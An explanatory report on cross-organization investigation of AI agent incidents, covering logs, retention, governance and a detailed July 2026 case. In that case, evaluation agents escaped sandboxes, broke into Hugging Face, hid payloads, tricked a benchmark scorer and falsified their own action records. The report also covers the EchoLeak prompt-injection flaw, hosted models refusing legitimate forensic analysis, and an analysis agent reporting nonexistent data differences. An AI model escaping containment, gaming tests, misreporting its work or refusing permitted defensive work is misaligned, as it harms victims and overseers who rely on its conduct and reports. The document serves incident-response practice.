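# Investigating incidents between AI agents and tools run by different organizations

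## Why no one holds the whole record

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly plans, acts through tools and observes the results. A tool is a function or service the agent can call, such as a web search, a payment system or a database of stock levels. Often one company runs the agent, another runs the tool, and a third hosts the model. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, define an incident as an event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. For example, an agent might leak private data or make an unauthorized purchase. When several companies are involved in an incident, an investigator has to reconstruct it from records each company keeps separately for its own purposes.

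Investigators have few settled methods, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent. Aviation's formal reporting systems gather detailed data on accidents and near misses, but public databases of AI incidents depend on news reports and voluntary submissions, which rarely include an agent's own records.

The organization that runs an agent, tool or service is its operator. Operators keep logs, which are time-stamped records of events in their own systems. A log ends at the trust boundary, where a request passes from one organization's control to another's. An operator can record anything on its own side of the boundary, but for the other side it has only what it sent and what came back.

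Software engineers can link scattered records by attaching a shared identifier to every record of the work that one request sets off. The linked records form a trace. Each operation in the trace has its own record, called a span, with a start, an end and a parent operation. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard through which agents call tools, a trace can start in the agent's application, follow a call to the tool's server and on to whatever that server calls, and appear as a single tree of spans (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But someone has to collect all the spans in one place to produce that tree, and companies do not send each other their internal records by default.

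*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) describes the simplest case of the resulting gap, with one agent and two observers. The company that hosts the model logs each input and output with a time, session and account, but sees nothing of what the agent does in the outside world. Whoever is on the receiving end sees the agent's actions and network traffic, but nothing that identifies the session or account. If a badly configured price-monitoring agent floods a company's servers with requests, the company can see the traffic but cannot trace it to the customer running the agent. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was in roughly this position in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into its systems.

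### A constructed example

Each additional company adds a boundary, as the following example shows, using invented companies and figures. A retailer runs a purchasing agent that keeps one product in stock. The agent's program runs on the retailer's servers, but its model runs elsewhere. The program sends each model request to a model router, a service that passes the request to one of several models or hosting companies and returns the answer. The purchasing agent negotiates a standing order with a supplier's sales agent, whose model the supplier runs in-house. Before each offer, the sales agent calls a stock-lookup tool, run by a warehouse company, that returns the number of units available. The example therefore has four main companies: the retailer, the router's operator, the supplier and the warehouse company.

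The standing order starts at 100 units, and the two agents raise it to about 900 over 14 rounds of revisions. The average increase is about 17 percent a round, small enough that no single revision might set off an alarm. Nobody at any of the companies chose the final figure, and each agent may have followed its instructions throughout.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, within limits that Walmart sets. The suppliers are still represented by humans, but the paper describes having an agent on both sides as a near-term extension.

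Suppose all four companies keep good logs. This is what each would have:

| Party | What it sees | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Its agent's instructions; every prompt and answer; all messages to and from the sales agent; the order after each round | The sales agent's instructions, model and reasoning; the stock lookups; for certain, which model behind the router answered |
| Model router | The retailer's account; the time and text of each prompt and answer; the model requested and the host it chose | What the purchasing agent did with an answer; anything about the supplier beyond text in the prompts; the warehouse company |
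| Supplier | Its agent's instructions, prompts and answers; the negotiation messages; each lookup and the figure it returned | The purchasing agent's instructions, model and reasoning; the router; how the warehouse company arrived at its figures |
| Warehouse company | The time of each lookup; the supplier's credential; the product code; the figure returned; its own stock database | The negotiation; the size of the order; the retailer; the reason for any lookup |

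The router holds copies of the supplier's messages, because the purchasing agent has to include them in its prompts to the model. But the router receives them as text from its own customer and cannot tell whether the supplier ever sent them. The warehouse company holds far less. Its log contains a series of almost identical lookups for one product, and nothing in them would look wrong to anyone.

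The retailer may not know that the warehouse company exists. Anita Srinivasan describes the general case in a 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog. One company's agent hands work to a second company's agent, which calls a third company's agent, and no human chose that combination. The company that started the chain may not know who else took part.

Many of the gaps in each party's record are deliberate. Under the design principles of the Model Context Protocol, a tool's server receives only the context it needs, the full conversation stays with the application that hosts the agent, and one server cannot see into another. Agent2Agent, a standard for messages between agents, takes a similar approach. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, it treats the agent at the other end as opaque: a caller gets a card that describes the agent,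 an identifier for the task and the states the task passes through, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. These limits protect the parties' privacy for good reason. A retailer does not want its supplier to know the highest price its agent may accept, and a warehouse company should not see either side's negotiating position. But the same limits hinder investigators after an incident.

### What an inquiry has to establish

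An inquiry into the growing order has four questions to answer: who acted, with which model, in what order, and why.

The supplier's log identifies the retailer, but the retailer may have many instances of its purchasing agent. An instance is one running copy, such as a single session. To tell which one acted, an investigator needs an agent identifier, a label or credential that belongs to that agent or instance and can be traced to its operator. It may also be unclear which model handled the request, because the retailer's log records the model the retailer asked for, but the router chose where to send the request.

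The order of events can change the explanation for them. A jump in the warehouse company's stock figure may have prompted the supplier's agent to propose a larger quantity, but only if the jump came first. The two events are recorded in different companies' logs, which use different clocks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) lists delays, inconsistent clocks and inconsistent data among the technical problems of reporting agent incidents, and raises the possibility that there is no single truth about what happened, only several versions. That seems too pessimistic for most of the example, where both sides hold copies of the same messages, but it is a fair warning about events that only one party recorded.

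The question of why depends on the other three and is easy to confuse with the question of blame. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for preserving evidence in systems of many agents, separates what happened, what caused it and who is accountable, and argues that current practice conflates them. The answers can point to different companies. Suppose the supplier's agent proposed the last increase because the warehouse company's tool returned a wrong figure, and the purchasing agent accepted. The supplier acted, the fault began at the warehouse company, and the retailer may still owe the money. Srinivasan argues that if such a dispute reaches court without a record of the instructions and data passed at each handoff, the plaintiff can hardly show which agent caused the harm, and the court has no evidence on which to divide the fault.

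### Who can demand the records

How much of the record an investigator can get depends on the governance the parties share. Writing for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, a research organization, sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organization governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organizations deploy agents under rules they have agreed on or that a platform sets for them. In open environments, there is no common authority.

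When one organization runs all the agents and tools, an investigator can in principle get every log by asking a colleague. The record may still have gaps, and even in a complete record the decisive step may be hard to pick out. Agents may also share a service account, so that the log shows that an agent acted but not who is responsible for it. Reid and colleagues recommend that organizations log the whole chain of execution and give every instance its own identifier, so that otherwise identical copies can be told apart.

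Federated governance creates a problem called a "broken attribution chain". Even if every participant logs its own agents well, the logs cannot be joined, because each company's records and identifiers apply only within its own systems. Before any incident occurs, the participants' agreement has to provide for identifiers that any participant can check, a shared log that reveals tampering, a signature from each participant on the record of its own agents' actions, and terms that name an arbitrator and a standard of evidence. The signature commits a company to its account but does not prove that the account is accurate.

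In open environments, nobody can issue identifiers to everyone or compel anyone to hand over a log, and an agent that causes trouble can come back under a new identity. Investigators have to rely on voluntary cooperation and the law. Chocron and colleagues think this is enough for any one case, since platform records, infrastructure logs, payment trails and legal process can usually lead to the operator. They worry about volume, because each incident needs its own investigation across several companies, and agents can produce incidents faster than people can investigate them.

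The constructed example does not fit neatly into one tier. The retailer and the supplier have a standing agreement, so their two agents fall under federated governance. The warehouse company has a contract with the supplier but not with the retailer, so the retailer has to get the lookup records through the supplier. Reid and colleagues treat an organization and the vendor that runs its model as joint deployers of a single agent, and on that view the router does not change the tier. That is reasonable for deciding who governs the agent, but it hides the fact that the router's logs belong to another company and the retailer can claim only what its service contract allows. Even a firm that governs all its own agents may therefore need another company's records.

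A company can also misjudge its tier. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers is no longer under singular governance as soon as a customer sends an agent instead, and the company may not notice.

### Causes, and the records that show them

An investigator's records need to be relevant to the possible causes of an incident. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three kinds, drawing on the study of human error in fields like aviation, where an accident usually has a chain of causes.

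System factors are features of an agent that stay the same between uses: its training data and methods, its system prompt (the standing instructions from its developer) and its scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its inputs and tools). Contextual factors are specific to one use, such as an ambiguous task, a tool that fails, or false or malicious information. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The term does not imply that the agent has a mind. Cognitive errors are the most immediate causes of the harm, and they result from system and contextual factors.

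Investigators need different records for system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. For system factors, they need the system prompt, logs from the scaffolding's components, the system's documentation, and its change logs, which show whether a recent update introduced the fault. For contextual factors, they need the user's prompts, the outside information the agent received, and each tool's version, permissions, errors, and state before and after the call. For cognitive errors, they mainly need the model's reasoning traces (the intermediate text it produces before an answer), its responses and actions, and the times and identifiers attached to them. To re-create the incident, they also need the exact model version and settings, and sometimes access to the model itself.

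EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let a malicious email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal confidential data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues identified three factors that may have contributed: scaffolding that failed to filter the email, the email itself, and the model's failure to treat the email's commands as untrusted. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the commands for a user's request or had recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. These possibilities need different fixes, and the records that might distinguish them were private. Even reasoning traces might not have settled the question, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

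EchoLeak involved one company's product, but in the constructed example, the same fact belongs to different categories on each side of the trust boundary. If the supplier has instructed its sales agent to push for larger orders, that instruction is a system factor for the sales agent. It reaches the purchasing agent only as context, in a persuasive message, and the retailer cannot trace that message further back without the supplier's records. Ezell and colleagues found no secure infrastructure for passing such sensitive material between organizations. The material may also be deleted before anyone can share it. They reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and kept none for some approved customers. If the 14 rounds had taken place weekly, a 30-day limit would have erased the first nine by the time the order reached its final size.

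Their framework also examines one agent at a time. An investigator who has every record can apply it to the purchasing agent and then to the sales agent, and find no error in either. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. In their 2026 work, they call the extreme case diffuse causation, where harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions and no single step is decisive.

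## The July 2026 case: how OpenAI and Hugging Face connected two investigations

In July 2026, Hugging Face investigated a break-in for about a week without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI had records that could have shown this, but for most of that week it did not know that its agents were involved. The two companies made the connection on July 20, when OpenAI told Hugging Face about credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

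The agents came from a test in which OpenAI was measuring its models with ExploitGym, a benchmark where agents find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents were supposed to stay inside sandboxes (isolated computing environments), but some reached the internet, got into Hugging Face's production systems and searched there for anything that would help them pass the test.

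### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real security warnings from routine noise, and it found the intrusion by connecting several warnings. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a software company's summary of the case, the system linked the warnings but misjudged their severity and did not page the staff on call. Hugging Face might otherwise have acted sooner. It shut the agents out on July 13.

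Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) followed on July 16. By then the company had a log of more than 17,000 events and was confident that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack. It did not know who ran the agents or which model they used. The model might have been a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. The company reported the incident to law enforcement and brought in outside forensic specialists.

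Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes its summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, dating from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. These are only the actions the company could recover, so the agents may have done more.

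Much of this record came from outside Hugging Face. The agents had taken over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. The application executed code that people submitted to it, and the agents used it as a base for the attack. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs the agents had left there. The logs contained the agents' commands and code submissions, which Hugging Face compared with its own logs from the machines that process datasets, its API (the interface through which other programs use the site) and the containers where the agents' commands ran.

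The outside sandbox had no direct network path to Hugging Face's internal cluster, so investigators could not match records from the two ends of a direct connection. The agents' commands had effects inside Hugging Face, and the results went back through the company's API and datasets the agents controlled. A single exchange could therefore leave one record in the sandbox and others at Hugging Face.

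The agents had also split up and encrypted many of their payloads, the pieces of code and data they sent. Hugging Face used a language model to work out the scheme. According to ZenML's summary, the decryption key had leaked across the logs, and Hugging Face used it to recover about four times as many stolen secrets as it had first found. Searching the logs for readable passwords and tokens would have missed most of these secrets.

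### Why the first models refused to help

Most of the 17,600 actions failed, and Hugging Face had to pick out the ones that mattered. It used analysis agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the days its usual methods would have taken.

Hugging Face had first tried models that other companies host. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. To analyze the attack, Hugging Face had to submit large amounts of malicious code and real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

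Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attack data, including live credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a program that gives trusted users its models without the restrictive filters, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That should help Hugging Face next time, but a company without such an arrangement may have to negotiate one during an attack.

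### From OpenAI's alert to the match

OpenAI had already received warnings. Its later technical report describes a June 27 alert about a scan for open network ports inside the company's research environment. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run. They also found that agents in the run were leaving each other messages in Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

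A second alert came on July 5, after heavy agent traffic caused an Artifactory outage. This time responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realize that the messages between agents were significant, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

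OpenAI read Hugging Face's disclosure and contacted the company on July 17. It was asking as a customer and possible victim, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The technical report is more specific, placing the contact on the day after the disclosure.

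On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual API calls by accounts associated with Artifactory. Investigators linked the activity to an ExploitGym run but saw no connection with Hugging Face. They then found that agents in an earlier run had used a file stored on the platform of a company that OpenAI calls only Organization 1. They analyzed the file and found a single user account there that the agents had turned into a storage and staging area. The agents had accessed the account with a credential that was already exposed on the internet.

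OpenAI preserved files from the account, and on July 20 its responders found Hugging Face credentials among them. They contacted Hugging Face so it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. It also said that in its own investigation it had found the same account at Organization 1 and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory system.

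The two companies now had three join keys, meaning values that appear in two parties' records and show that the records concern the same event. The credentials came first, but they were not conclusive alone because credentials can be copied, and the agents had found some of theirs in public, where another intruder could have found them too. OpenAI says only that the match meant the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The hostname was stronger evidence because it belonged to a particular OpenAI system. The account at Organization 1 linked both investigations to the same staging area, which neither company owned.

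All three keys were by-products of the attack, not agent identifiers. An agent identifier might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI without an exchange of findings. If Hugging Face already had the hostname when it published its disclosure on July 16, it had not recognized whose it was.

The Record questions whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not turned to an open-weight model. OpenAI would probably still have discovered the activity on its network, since its own monitoring raised the July 19 alert. The files at Organization 1 would also still have pointed toward Hugging Face. But Hugging Face could confirm the link quickly only because it already knew which credentials the intruder had taken.

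OpenAI announced its role on July 21. The Record noted that the two companies described materially different ways in. OpenAI mentioned stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. These were different parts of the same attack. According to the later technical report, agents found exposed user credentials on July 10, and on July 11 one of them published a malicious dataset on Hugging Face's platform.

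Other details took longer to settle. Hugging Face had mentioned a package registry without naming the product. On July 28, OpenAI identified it as Artifactory and said that its models had broken into four accounts on four services. The next day, Forlini reports, Hugging Face amended its description of the incident to clarify that the agents had compromised a Modal customer's application, not Modal itself.

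The evidence was spread over four places:

| Place | Records there | Use in the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning; messages between agents; security alerts | Identified the agents and models, and gave evidence of their aims |
| Hugging Face | Logs from its processing machines, API and containers; details of the credentials it had replaced | Traced what the intruder did inside the company and confirmed the match |
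| Organization 1 | Files in one user's account, including credentials and payloads, which agents stored from July 9 to 13 | Led OpenAI to Hugging Face |
| The Modal customer's sandbox | The agents' logs of what they ran there | Gave Hugging Face the commands to compare with its own logs |

### The METR and Redwood Research inquiry

OpenAI also let three outside researchers examine part of its record. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on August 26, reports their findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research; both organizations study risks from AI. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The original plan was for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, in part to fill gaps they had pointed out in the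 data.

OpenAI set the inquiry's date range, June 26 to July 13. The parties agreed on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the influence of the benchmark. Assessing OpenAI's safeguards and investigation was outside the inquiry's scope, so it did not evaluate how OpenAI handled the alerts of June 27 and July 5, although both fall within the date range.

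The investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6. OpenAI told them that it had switched to a new copy of Artifactory that day, which erased the messages on the agents' board, and that the investigators were not missing any critical steps. They could not verify this independently.

The investigators had much better evidence for July 7 to 13. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent run, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. These runs were a small share of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, but OpenAI had searched for the ones that used the board. To test their coverage, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.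 Many transcripts had pieces missing, so they estimated their coverage at a little over 90 percent.

About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents had falsified records of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts, which is one reason to want logs that reveal tampering.

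The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had inferred from its evidence that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents spent most of their effort learning how the test was scored so they could trick the scorer. Many of the agents were already sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Hugging Face would have had difficulty telling the two motives apart, since either would lead agents to search for material about the benchmark.

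There are good reasons to question the inquiry's independence. METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI supplied the evidence, and the investigators could ask for more but could not search its systems themselves. They also could not run the research model that had carried out most of the attack.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and withheld some figures to protect intellectual property. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes a removal.

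METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and it worried that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. The report says this worry affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. This admission is candid but damaging, because readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been different.

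Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. As at Hugging Face, the model's safeguards initially hindered the work, until OpenAI provided the model without them. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, more than the investigators could check closely. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The model also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out.

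They also could not explain why a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. They suspect that some outside process killed the agents but do not know what it was. OpenAI's infrastructure logs might contain the answer.

### What outsiders found in public

Some of the evidence was on the open internet. During the incident, the security company HiddenLayer identified two public repositories that the agents were using to pass material. It cataloged 544 objects in them and retrieved 510, including the source code of many of the agents' tools.

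A larger collection surfaced in September. According to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, three people at a startup called Parse learned on September 11 that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. They searched for traces in services that scan web addresses and found a chain of shortened links. Each link contained a fragment of code and the location of the next link. The fragments from one chain formed a script for scanning Hugging Face's internal network. Another chain referred to OpenAI's Artifactory, and the two together suggested a connection with the July attack.

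With several collaborators, they went through millions of links and rebuilt more than 80,000 payloads. Hugging Face confirmed that these matched material from its own investigation and that it had already revoked the credentials in them. It had known that the agents used link shorteners, but not about this list of links, which had been publicly accessible for more than two months. Hugging Face already had the payloads, so they added little to its reconstruction. But they came from a source that neither company controlled, so outsiders could use them to check part of Hugging Face's account.

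## Opening an inquiry: finding the parties and saving their records

Whoever opens an inquiry has to find out which companies were involved and get each of them to stop deleting records, often before anyone knows which records matter. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their findings on July 20, 11 days after the intrusion began. If the agents had belonged to an ordinary customer of a model provider that deletes prompts after 30 days, the provider would have deleted the earliest prompts 19 days later.

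*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST recommends that responders establish the sequence of events and its root causes, and preserve the integrity and provenance of the evidence. The guidance leaves out detailed procedures because NIST decided that they now change too often for a single fixed document.

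It also defines an incident as a threat to information systems or a breach of law or security policy. In the constructed example, where two agents raised a standing order from 100 units to about 900, nobody broke in and perhaps nobody broke a rule. A retailer that waits for its security team to declare an incident may lose the records first.

### Working outward from the harm

The investigator starts with the record closest to the harm. For the retailer, this is the entry in its ordering system for the last revision, with its time, order number and quantity. The investigator then traces whatever fed into the entry back to where it entered the retailer's control, and whatever followed from the entry forward to where it left. Each of these points is a trust boundary. For each one, the investigator notes the operators on both sides, the time of the crossing and any value that both sides probably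 recorded, such as an account name or order number.

The retailer deals directly with the model router and the supplier. The router relies on the company that hosted the model, and the supplier relies on the warehouse company. Any of these companies may also rent servers from a cloud host, which keeps its own records of activity in the customer's account. The retailer can identify the router and the supplier from contracts, invoices and credentials, but only those two can name the companies they rely on. Since the supplier may take a week to reply, the retailer's first letter should ask the supplier to forward the preservation request to every outside service its agent called.

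Some parties learn late that they were involved. The startup Parse learned only in September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June. By then, any logs of those attempts kept for only 30 days would have expired. Other parties make contact themselves. Nelson and colleagues recommend that every organization give outsiders a way to report incidents, including attacks that appear to come from the organization's own systems. Companies that run agents especially need this, because an outsider may know what an agent is doing before the company does.

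### Asking companies to keep records

A preservation request only asks a company to keep records, so the company can agree to it and argue about disclosure later. The request should give a time window in UTC with a margin on both sides, the known join keys and the types of record needed. It should also cover the agent's system prompt and the tool's version and settings, which a routine update can overwrite. The sender should ask each company when its records will expire and deal first with those that expire soonest, even if another company looks more suspicious.

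A company generally doesn't have to save records just because another company asks it to. A contract may require it to, and Nelson and colleagues recommend that contracts with suppliers cover incident disclosure and information sharing. US courts can penalize a company that loses electronic records after it should have expected a lawsuit. US government agencies can require communications and remote computing providers to keep existing records for 90 days, and can extend this by another 90. A harmed company with no contract may therefore gain time by going to law enforcement early, as Hugging Face did.

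An injured third party can also cite some providers' own terms when asking them to keep records. OpenAI, for example, can keep its abuse-monitoring logs beyond 30 days where this is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm".

Inside the investigator's own company, repairs can destroy evidence. Nelson and colleagues describe a trade-off between recovering quickly and investigating thoroughly. In July, OpenAI's switch to a new copy of Artifactory erased the agents' earlier messages. Responders should copy a system before rebuilding it, note who made the copy and when, and store a hash of it, a fixed-length fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the copy. NIST does not expect a formal chain of custody for every incident, but keeping one is worthwhile when companies may sue each other.

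### What each party keeps, and for how long

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company normally keeps prompts and answers sent through its API for up to 30 days, and content that its safety systems flag for up to two years. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets 30 days as the minimum for the company's most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2. With a few exceptions, the model router OpenRouter stores prompts and answers only if the customer opts in, but it stores metadata such as token counts for every request.

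Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives each customer a 90-day history of changes to resources in its account, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*. Logs of calls to the models it hosts are off by default, according to *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Even when turned on, these logs omit calls made through some of the service's endpoints, so an empty log does not prove that no calls were made.

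| Party | Records to request | Default retention |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts and answers; times; account; request identifiers; model version; safety flags | OpenAI: up to 30 days for abuse-monitoring logs; data of agents it hosts until the customer deletes it. Anthropic: up to 30 days for most models and at least 30 for the most capable; up to 2 years for flagged content |
| Model router | Model requested; model and host used; times; token counts; any stored prompts and answers | OpenRouter: metadata only, unless the customer turns on content logging, which lasts at least 3 months |
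| Tool operator | Time, credential, input and result of each call; tool version; the data behind the result | No common default |
| Agent operator | System prompt; agent version; conversations; tool calls and results; human approvals | No common default |
| Cloud host | Changes to the account; access to stored files; model calls | AWS: 90 days for account changes; file access and model calls only if the customer had turned on logging |

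The agent operator usually has the fullest record. Grafana's *Data handling and privacy* describes a monitoring product that can store system prompts, messages, tool calls, tool results and a code identifying the agent's version in one place. But the operator decides what to send to it and may have kept only a sample of its traces. Tool operators set their own retention rules. A customer's retention settings with OpenAI do not apply to outside tool servers, so a tool operator may still have data that the model provider never kept.

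Who holds the prompts can also depend on which service the customer uses to reach the model. AWS's *Data retention* requires customers who use Fable models through its Bedrock service to let AWS keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days. AWS does not share them with Anthropic, so a request sent only to Anthropic would miss them.

### Zero retention and customer-held records

Some customers arrange for the provider to keep no prompts or answers after processing a request. In the version that OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. Automated systems look for misuse across related requests, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer can choose to share more for an investigation.

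Anthropic is moving in a similar direction. In June 2026 it began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models because some attacks are visible only across many requests, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Many companies in regulated industries objected. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* then announced a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. The Stack reports that customers' retention policies will apply to that data.

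These arrangements make it more likely that a record exists somewhere. But the agent's operator may have the only copy, with none at the provider to check it against, and may also have the most to lose from the inquiry. Investigators should therefore send the operator a request at once, and ask the provider for whatever account data, usage data and alerts it still has.

They should also ask which of the provider's features the agent used, because zero retention has exceptions. Under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, it does not cover agents that run on Anthropic's own hosting service, and those agents' transcripts remain until the customer deletes them. Anthropic may also keep flagged content for up to two years, even under a zero-retention agreement.

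### Logs that only some customers buy

A preservation request cannot recover activity that was never logged. OpenRouter's optional content logging covers only requests made after the customer enables it. AWS customers cannot look up past data events, such as someone opening a stored file, unless they had already set up logging for them, which may cost extra. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, Gemini API logs are available only to projects with billing enabled and are kept for 55 days by default.

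A 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service showed that detecting an attack can depend on which logs a customer has paid for. Storm-0558, a hacking group that Microsoft links to China, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge access credentials and get into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 review, the State Department, rather than Microsoft, detected the intrusion. It did so in June 2023, through an alert it had written for a log of access to individual mailbox items. The department had this log only because it paid for a premium license, and customers on cheaper licenses could not have run the same check.

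The department told Microsoft, which then identified other victims. Microsoft later made the log available to more customers at no extra charge and extended the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. But Microsoft could not establish how the group had obtained the key. It said in September 2023 that, because of its retention policies, it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft.

It is therefore worth asking a shared tool's other customers what they logged. If the warehouse company's stock figures were wrong, another of its customers may have a record that shows it.

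### Comparing evidence without handing it over

Nelson and colleagues note that organizations working together on an incident usually have no authority over one another. These organizations may want to know whether their evidence matches before deciding how much to disclose.

One way is to compare hashes. Each party hashes its indicators (values linked to the incident, such as credentials or file contents) with the same function and shares only the results. Identical inputs always give identical hashes, and nobody can practically work backward from a hash to a long random value. Trying every possible value of a credential with 128 random bits would take about 10²¹ years at 10 billion guesses a second, roughly the speed of a fast graphics card. Hugging Face and OpenAI could safely have compared such credentials this way.

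Hashing does not hide a value that someone can guess. Suppose the retailer suspects that the supplier's agent learned the highest price the purchasing agent could accept, and sends the supplier a hash of that price to check. If the price is a whole number of cents up to $1,000, the supplier can hash all 100,000 possibilities in about 10 microseconds and see which one matches. Hashing all 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the older internet addressing system, would take less than half a second. Someone might also guess a hostname by trying the names of common software products in front of AI companies' domains.

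Adding a secret key to the hash keeps outsiders from guessing values, but not the two parties, because both need the key. *Private set intersection* avoids this problem. In one version, the retailer has a secret number *a* and the supplier a secret number *b*. They turn each value into a number *h* in a suitable mathematical group. The retailer raises its numbers to the power *a* and sends them to the supplier, which raises them to the power *b*. They process the supplier's numbers in the opposite order. Since (*hᵃ*)*ᵇ* = (*hᵇ*)*ᵃ*, equal values produce equal results, but neither party can test a guess alone. Either could still add guesses to its list, so they need to agree on a maximum list length.

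Bounded queries suit facts that do not depend on an exact match. The retailer might ask whether the warehouse company reported more than 5,000 units of a product between 14:00 and 14:10 on a given day. The warehouse company can answer yes or no without giving the retailer access to its database. But several answers together can reveal an exact value. Seventeen well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find one price among 100,000, so the parties should limit the number and subject of the questions in advance.

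When the evidence is too complicated for either method, both parties can give their records to a neutral analyst who reports only agreed findings. The analyst can compare whole conversations, but then holds both companies' secrets, perhaps including working credentials. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, describes a similar role in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure*. An optional coordinator helps the finders of a software vulnerability and the affected vendors handle and disclose it. The guidelines cover vulnerabilities, not disputes over incidents, so they do not settle what an analyst may demand from either side.

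### Who should lead

NIST suggests that an organization consider naming a lead for each incident. FIRST's 2020 update allows several coordinators but recommends one lead to reduce confusion, according to PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms*. When several companies are involved, the choice of lead affects what the inquiry can find.

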